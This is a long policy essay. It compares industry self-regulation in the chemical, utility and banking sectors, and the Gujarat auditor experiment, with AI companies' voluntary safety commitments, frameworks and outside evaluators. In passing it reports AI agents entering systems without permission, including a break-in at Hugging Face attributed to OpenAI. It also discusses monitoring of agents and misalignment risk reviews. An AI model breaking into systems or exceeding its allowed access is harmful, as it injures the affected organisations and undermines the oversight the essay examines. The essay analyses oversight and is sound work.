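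The association made participation a condition of membership. It wrote ten guiding principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices on subjects such as emergency response, pollution prevention and employee safety. The codes required companies to have certain practices in place but let them decide what results to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle have complied by using less office paper.

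Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but at the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members used the phrase "velvet glove, but no iron fist" to describe its recent move to offer help to companies that were falling behind.

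King and Lenox could test the programme because a separate law required manufacturing plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected these reports annually since 1987 and published them as the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

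The companies in the programme were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than the rest. They also polluted more than their size and line of business predicted, as adverse selection would lead one to expect. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies. But this method depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

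Meanwhile the whole industry was getting cleaner. Its toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have announced large reductions made under Responsible Care. The comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably did not cause them. King and Lenox mention a more generous interpretation, in which the programme may have turned the attention of activists and regulators on the companies outside it. That would explain why non-members improved faster after 1990 while members continued at their old pace. If so, the programme did some good, but membership would still be no evidence in a member's favour.

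The comparison may also be unfair to members. If companies join because they are struggling to cut pollution and want help, they'll lag behind others even if the help works. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if officials in New Jersey put pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, and its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Plants like this one give a cleaner test of what membership does. The test would fail if Dow applied what it had learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for that kind of problem.

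They concluded that struggling companies had been more likely to join, so simple comparisons made the programme look worse than it was. Yet the corrected estimates still showed no average improvement. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants had toxicity-weighted air pollution 7–9% higher, relative to their size, than similar plants outside the programme. Their final study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. Because the estimates differ so much, their direction deserves more weight than the exact figure.

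The best evidence for Responsible Care is *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. Matching member plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, but even that was worth $180 million a year.

So over the same years the programme seems to have made accidents at plants less likely without reducing pollution. One plausible reason is that the industry set it up after an accident. An explosion makes the news and hurts every company's share price, whereas a small increase in solvent emissions is just recorded in a database. Members may have kept the part of the promise that protected their shared reputation.

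Membership in Responsible Care also brought fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency, and possibly more lenient ones, according to *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018). Planned inspections are those that a plant's recent conduct does not trigger. The relief was modest, because the overall chance of an inspection did not fall. If the accident studies are right, the agency had some reason to go easier on members, but an environmental regulator that did the same would have been rewarding some of the industry's dirtier companies.

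### Responsible Care after certification

King and Lenox recommended "informed outsiders" who could check members and impose sanctions. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited their research with a direct role in improving the programme. From 2005 the association required every member to obtain third-party certification. The earlier studies can't show whether that helped, because research on the programme had stopped at 2001 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

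Later studies have not found that certification fixes the problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) uses data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after certification became mandatory with the change at similar plants outside the programme. On average, certification had no detectable effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied much the same approach to accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

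An insignificant result doesn't rule out a small improvement, and members that prepared for certification before 2005 would have made one harder to detect. A simpler explanation is that plants may be able to pass the audits without emitting any less. The American Chemistry Council's *Measuring our progress to enhance our performance* describes the audits as confirming that members meet the programme's requirements, which may still be mostly about management practices. Certification might still have discouraged some poor performers from joining, which would make membership a better signal, but studies of members' average results do not show whether it did.

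The council now also publishes results, but only for its members. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Members' figures would have looked good in the 1990s too, and only the comparison with other companies showed that members were lagging.

Other voluntary programmes have done better and worse than Responsible Care. The EPA (2016) described the evidence on national voluntary programmes as mixed and noted that researchers had evaluated relatively few of them. One early study of the agency's own 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their toxic releases, found that participants cut more than non-participants but missed the overall goal. Later studies were less favourable.

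### Early and late joiners

Companies may join the same programme for different reasons, and when they join can help to show why. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied Climate Challenge, an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry to limit greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. The industry hoped the agreement would make a law unnecessary. Each utility chose its own commitment and reported on it every year. The department reviewed the reports but imposed no penalties for failure, and a utility could leave at any time.

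The sample was 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 helped negotiate the rules and then joined early, at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995. Another 21 joined between the end of 1995 and 1998, and 49 never joined.

The early joiners faced several kinds of pressure. Members of Congress from their states voted for environmental laws more often, and the companies spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the main trade association and to be among the biggest sellers in their state. They had spent more on air pollution controls before the programme began, so they had earlier work to point to. The department had also suggested that early reductions might earn credit under any future law.

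The late joiners faced no more political pressure than the utilities that stayed out, and they had spent less on pollution controls. They probably joined to be associated with the utilities already taking part. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit organisation put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. In October 1996 the department announced that participants had promised reductions equivalent to 44 million metric tons of carbon. A utility that joined after that could be named as a participant in a successful initiative and reasonably expect nobody to notice if it did little.

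Delmas and Montes-Sancho then compared carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000, adjusting for the factors that made a utility likely to join early, late or never. Early joiners cut their emissions significantly more than non-participants, but late joiners and participants as a whole did not. The size of the early joiners' advantage is unclear, because the paper reports 14.1% but its worked example implies a fall of about 70%. It is also hard to know how much of the reduction the programme caused, since utilities under that much pressure might have cut emissions without it.

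An outsider who had only the final list of participants would have learned almost nothing from finding a utility's name on it. A list showing when each utility joined would have been much more useful. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggested that the early joiners, who had the most to lose if the programme collapsed, put up with the others because a long list was worth having even if some participants did nothing.

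### Leaving when the politics change

Free exit mattered little to Climate Challenge, because the pressure on utilities lasted about as long as the programme. It mattered more to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, helped to launch in 2021 with United Nations backing. According to Castanet's *Mark Carney-launched Net-Zero Banking Alliance votes to shut down*, the alliance had more than 140 member banks at its peak. They promised to set science-based targets for bringing the emissions linked to their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, and to report publicly on their carbon footprints.

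Joining the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 was popular and had few drawbacks at first. By late 2024, Republican politicians in the United States were accusing members of collusion, and Donald Trump had won the presidential election. TriplePundit's *As the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Fades Into History, Biodiversity Takes Center Stage* reports that Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and other American banks left around the end of that year. Canada's largest banks followed in January 2025, and HSBC, UBS and Barclays left that summer. In October 2025 the remaining members voted to close the alliance and left its guidance online.

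The banks' departure does not show that they had never been serious. As with joining, leaving is informative only if serious banks would have been much less likely to do it. Here serious and unserious banks faced the same pressure, and membership itself had become a legal risk. *NZAM Revived* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports a parallel case among asset managers. Republican-led states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard and cited their membership of climate initiatives. Vanguard settled for almost $30 million and agreed to stay out of initiatives that advocate emissions targets. A bank that cared a great deal about the climate could have decided that it would do more good outside the alliance than in court.

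Some banks said they would keep their climate commitments after leaving. Morgan Stanley said its commitment "remains unchanged" and that it would keep reporting against its 2030 targets, according to TRT World's *Morgan Stanley leaves climate coalition, days before Trump takes office*. Statements like this are easy to make, but outsiders can compare them with what the banks do next. The early signs for the sector as a whole are poor. In October 2026, Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reported that leading banks were weakening, and in some cases withdrawing, their climate policies. The same month, the TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), a review of 36 large banks, found that they were still at an early stage in supporting a low-carbon economy.

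The asset managers' initiative survived by asking less of its members. When it reopened in 2026, it had dropped its references to net zero by 2050 and had more than 250 signatories, down from about 330. None of the world's nine largest asset managers rejoined, although some of their European subsidiaries did.

### What carries over to AI

By the signalling test, signing the White House accord in September 2026 was weak evidence that a company was serious. The accord bound nobody, companies could leave without penalty, and a company that cared only about its image had good reason to attend the lunch and sign. The December deadlines add some cost, but six companies of this size can easily afford an auditor and a new team. An unserious company would expect to lose much more if it let its auditor publish bad findings or gave its safety team the power to stop a release. A roadmap that includes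 such terms would therefore be better evidence about a company than its signature was.

AI companies share a reputation, much as chemical companies do. OpenAI was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, which helped bring five other companies to the White House. Like the chemical companies after Bhopal, they have good reason to want one another's systems under control, and just as good a reason to settle for looking as if they do. If the chemical industry is a guide, they will work hardest on failures that make the news, such as another break-in, and less on harms that build up quietly.

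Climate Challenge suggests treating early and late signatories differently. The six are highly visible and under political pressure, as the early utilities were, which is some reason to expect more of them than of companies that join once the accord is respectable. Companies also joined the White House's 2023 commitments in stages, and the scores that Wang and colleagues gave all sixteen, including the members of the Frontier Model Forum, allow a rough comparison of early and late signatories. The banks' experience shows how quickly such pressure can reverse. The accord depends on an administration that wants it, and four of the six signatories already face an antitrust lawsuit, so a company that wanted to leave would have a publicly acceptable excuse.

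AI has nothing like the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox acknowledged that they had studied one of the most measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of them, because no public register records, on a common definition and for every developer, how often AI agents enter systems without permission or how often a company finds a dangerous fault after release.

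A register would not be enough to repeat the chemical studies, which also needed companies outside the programme for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose Responsible Care partly because, in other concentrated industries, almost every firm tends to adopt a programme at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. The six AI companies signed on the same day, and there are few similar developers to compare them with. Even with good data, researchers would have to rely on changes over time and close study of individual companies.

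A register could also make companies that report honestly look worse. King and Lenox recognised that members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The danger is greater with AI, because a company has to detect an incident before it can report one. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more break-ins than one that barely monitors them, so a simple count would make the less careful developer appear safer. A useful register would need to record both the number of incidents each company found and how much of its agents' activity it monitors.

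## How far AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies publish a lot about their safety work, and researchers have compared it with the companies' promises. The most detailed comparison, by Wang and colleagues, covers the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. Seven companies signed first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

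### From eight promises to thirty questions

The commitments were hard to score because the three-page text mixed specific actions with general aims, such as "protecting children", and gave no way to tell whether a company had done enough. The researchers therefore picked out 30 short passages, two to seven for each commitment, and wrote a yes-or-no criterion for each passage. For each of the sixteen companies, they asked whether its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met each criterion. Two researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

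For example, the companies had promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The researchers checked whether each company keeps its weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it for their jobs. Evidence of good cybersecurity in general did not count.

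Anthropic earned the first point by describing specific protections for its weights, and the second by mentioning an insider-risk programme in its safety policy. It missed the third because the policy discussed access controls without saying that they covered the weights, so it scored 67%. OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67%, with points for the secure environment and the limits on access. Google and Amazon earned one point each and the other eleven companies none. The average across all sixteen was 17%. In their detailed results, however, the researchers credited Palantir with all three points, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.

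A company may get a zero here for several reasons. Some of these companies hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Meta published the weights of its flagship Llama models for anyone to download. A company may also protect its weights well without saying so publicly, as its security staff might advise.

The companies averaged 53% across all eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

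### What a score of 83% means

OpenAI's score of 83% means that the researchers found public documents from the company that met 25 of their 30 criteria, not that it kept 83% of its promises. The companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments, so a company that published little could have kept the other seven and still scored badly.

The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments. The researchers relied only on what companies published about themselves, not on leaks or press reports, so a company that announced a good policy and then ignored it would have kept its points. They also gave credit for a useful step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of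 child abuse material.

The highest-scoring commitment, at 92%, was to mark AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them. Companies that made no models for generating images or sound received full marks. Anthropic received 4 of its 24 points this way. Without that commitment, Anthropic would score 77% and OpenAI 81%.

The researchers rejected some of the companies' claims, though. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, as proof that it had kept the promise on outside reporting. It got no credit because it had not said that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta argued that publishing information about its models counted as sharing information with other companies, but the researchers disagreed.

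Nobody scored the companies before they signed, and the study has no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. A company that was already testing its models in early 2023 would get the same credit as one that started because of the pledge. The scores therefore can't show additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the initiative.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. The top four founded it in July 2023, the month of the first White House signing, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

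The Forum may have helped its members do better by publishing technical reports, some of which are meant to help companies meet their voluntary commitments. Membership also raised their scores directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence on two of the questions about sharing information. But those questions account for two of the 30 points, so they can explain at most 7 of the 34 percentage points in the gap.

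Selection probably explains more, because the founders were already among the leading developers, with staff and publications to match. The July 2023 commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which few other companies were trying to build. If so, the pattern is the opposite of the one in Responsible Care, where the companies that joined polluted more than their size and business predicted.

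Early signatories also scored higher, at 69% for the July 2023 group against 45% for the September group. This nearly repeats the finding about Forum members, because the July group consisted of the Forum's six eventual members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, so signing early did not guarantee a high score. But Inflection was much smaller than most of the other six, so its score can't show whether they did better because of the Forum or because of advantages they already had. Scoring Amazon and Meta before and after they joined might have shown this, but the researchers scored each company only once.

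### The 2024 elections accord

In February 2024, 27 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. It contained eight commitments on detecting, labelling and countering AI-generated content meant to deceive voters.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, assessed the companies' pledges a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It used their replies to a May 2024 letter from Senator Mark Warner, the progress reports published on the accord's website that September, and their answers to questions the Brennan Center sent in December.

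About 85% of the companies answered the senator, while fewer than half answered on either of the other two occasions. Across the three occasions, they addressed an average of 66% of the eight commitments. Google gave the senator details, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. The social media platform X told him that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but did not describe any mechanism.

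The Brennan Center accepted every claim as true, so these figures are even weaker evidence of what the companies did than the White House scores are. They do show where companies stayed silent, which broke their pledge to be transparent with the public. They also show that the companies' willingness to answer depended heavily on who was asking. Nearly all of them responded to the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who could not fine them but could embarrass them. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of any major election in 2024, but this is little evidence of the accord's effect, since the disinformation might not have changed any result without the accord either.

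### The Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that outsiders could check more easily. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework setting thresholds above which a risk from its models would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies were to release details of the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

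By December 2025 four more companies had signed, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, signed later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The remaining two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

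The timing suggests that the pledge had some effect. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, all before the pledge. But METR (2025) listed nine more by March 2025, just after the deadline, although xAI's was still a draft. Companies that sell in Europe may also have been preparing for the European Union's AI Act. The effect seems to have ended after the deadline, because METR's December list contained the same twelve companies.

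Publishing a framework was only part of the promise, and a published framework with gaps can't serve the promise's purpose. The frameworks describe how a company will test for severe risks, protect its model weights, limit misuse and assign responsibility, but the company sets its own thresholds and decides when a model has crossed them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that even the fuller, updated frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. They found no procedure at xAI for linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

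### The AI Safety Index

The index is the most recent broad assessment of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. It arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

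Anthropic ranked first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta had improved from a D, while OpenAI had fallen from a C+ and xAI from a D. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems much more capable than people, with no company scoring above a D+.

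Unlike the White House scores, these grades reflect the experts' own ideas of good practice, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still fail. Each expert also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. Several of the experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have long argued that the industry is moving too fast. Even so, the four companies that appear in both studies rank in the same order, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places.

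| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Framework published by December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Did not sign | No | D− |
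| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |

### Changing the promise

The index reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

Before April 2025 OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", but it then revised its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the reason for the revision was "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

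Fourteen months after signing the elections accord, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in the framework, which sets risk thresholds, saying that such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" as severe harms. The blogger thezvi quoted this reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and found it unconvincing. OpenAI said it would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations.

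Anthropic made the largest change to its voluntary commitments in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards for future models are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

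Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It said that tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the federal government had made little progress on safety, and that one company might be unable to build some of the planned safeguards. It also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. To compensate, it promised to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of safety goals. It would grade itself on the goals but did not treat them as binding.

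In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund give the fullest assessment of the change. They disliked it at first but later viewed it more favorably. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguards already in place.

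However, Williams and Freund wrote that many people had taken the promise to pause as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. The policy was safety-washing by the definition used here, whatever Anthropic intended, because it seemed to restrain the company more than its terms did. OpenAI's original rule had a similar effect, since it lasted only until OpenAI decided to change it.

Both companies cited rivals' conduct as a reason to loosen a promise. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company may do little good if the others continue. But a leading AI company nearly always has a rival it can point to, and each company decides for itself whether that rival's conduct releases it from its promise.

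Neither company broke its own framework by rewriting it. The Seoul pledge is more awkward for them, because they made it jointly and have not withdrawn it. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* last changed in February 2025, when more companies signed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are therefore still on record as promising not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds. A company could weaken its framework and still keep this promise by raising its thresholds, which the pledge allows.

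### Smaller changes, in both directions

Companies have also made smaller changes, some of them improvements, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first put its third level of safeguards into effect, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by ordinary users was more likely. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of a risk report. In July it reduced guaranteed access to the unredacted reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 staff, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

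Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, a risk close to the one OpenAI had dropped, as well as misaligned models and models used only inside the company. But the index reviewers could not tell which body in the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement. Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks but had no way to audit whether it follows its framework. The reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which makes its whistleblower policy less convincing.

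### When the thresholds arrived

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a coming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level in the company's framework, for hacking. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that this was possible, and from then on it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September it confirmed the rating, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the Critical level.

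OpenAI's pause and safeguards are some of the better evidence that a published threshold can change what a company does. The safeguards took substantial resources, and monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. But the pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have put any company under pressure to act, so the framework doesn't fully explain it. OpenAI admitted that it had not previously monitored every run in which its models used tools.

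OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching the levels it anticipated. OpenAI had good reason to update it, but rewriting the rules just as a model reaches the top threshold could also let the company make them easier to meet.

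So far, most published changes have gone the other way. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next and said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also said its internal safety group and a board committee "may" review its decisions, which does not guarantee that they will.

Anthropic announced its own pause at the end of November, delaying the early training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Its policy requires a delay only under certain conditions, such as having a clear lead with a highly capable model, and the company decides whether they apply. The delay slows Anthropic's work, so it is better evidence of seriousness than signing a commitment,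 but the company can end it at any time.

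## Who checks the companies, and who chooses the checkers

An outside check should stop a company from being the only judge of whether it has followed its own rules. Under the White House accord, each signatory must hire an external auditor or evaluator by the end of December 2026. The value of that check depends on who selects and pays the checker, what the checker may see and publish, which standard the checker applies, and who has to act on a bad result. Weakness in one of these areas can undo the rest. For example, an auditor who sees everything can still only advise the company if they can publish nothing and nobody has to act on their findings.

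The best evidence concerns selection and payment, and it comes from a field experiment on pollution auditors in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these strict rules, the board, the auditors and the factories all thought the reports unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 to carry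 out at a textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for two years, while the other 240 stayed under the existing rules.

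Under the new rules, each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, who never audited these plants, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

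The colleges also rechecked some plants audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, including 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the standard, compared with about 5% under the new rules.

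Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen it. So the possibility that better auditors volunteered for the new scheme does not explain the result.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. Every plant in the sample faced the same board, so the experiment can't show what honest reports would have achieved without a board willing to act on them.

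The researchers introduced all the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one. They argued that the parts depend on one another. A plant can bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecks the readings. Rechecks do little if lenient auditors still get rehired, and neither measure helps if the fee doesn't cover the work. The full package did not end false reporting. Auditors working under it placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

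The accord resembles the untreated half of the sample. Each company will hire its own auditor, no clause stops it from replacing one whose findings it dislikes, and nobody will recheck the auditor's work. Hiring well-known firms with reputations to protect, rather than small audit shops like those in Gujarat, might not solve this, since reputation did not prevent a similar problem among credit rating agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

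A bigger difference is that dust has an agreed unit and a legal limit, while two honest evaluators with the same access to an AI company could reach different conclusions about its models. That makes AI evaluations harder to recheck. It probably also worsens the incentive problem, because a lenient opinion is harder to expose than a false reading.

### METR at Anthropic

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR, the non-profit that tracks the companies' safety frameworks, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. Companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, and METR puts some of that free use toward its own research and engineering. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Anthropic therefore has no fee to withhold, but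 it can withhold access to its models, and it sets the terms on which METR may publish.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have shown up. They also read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the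 public evidence suggested.

A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but quite misleading. The review also shows why outside access is useful, since readers of the public report could not have learned from it that the private one was less reassuring.

The terms of this review were weak. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for that, as it does for an earlier case. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. But even an unused veto is a problem for readers,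 because they wouldn't know if a review had been blocked.

METR's terms have improved since early 2026. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI held approval rights over publication, and METR did not present the exercise as robust accountability. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture, but METR may describe the kind of information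 removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

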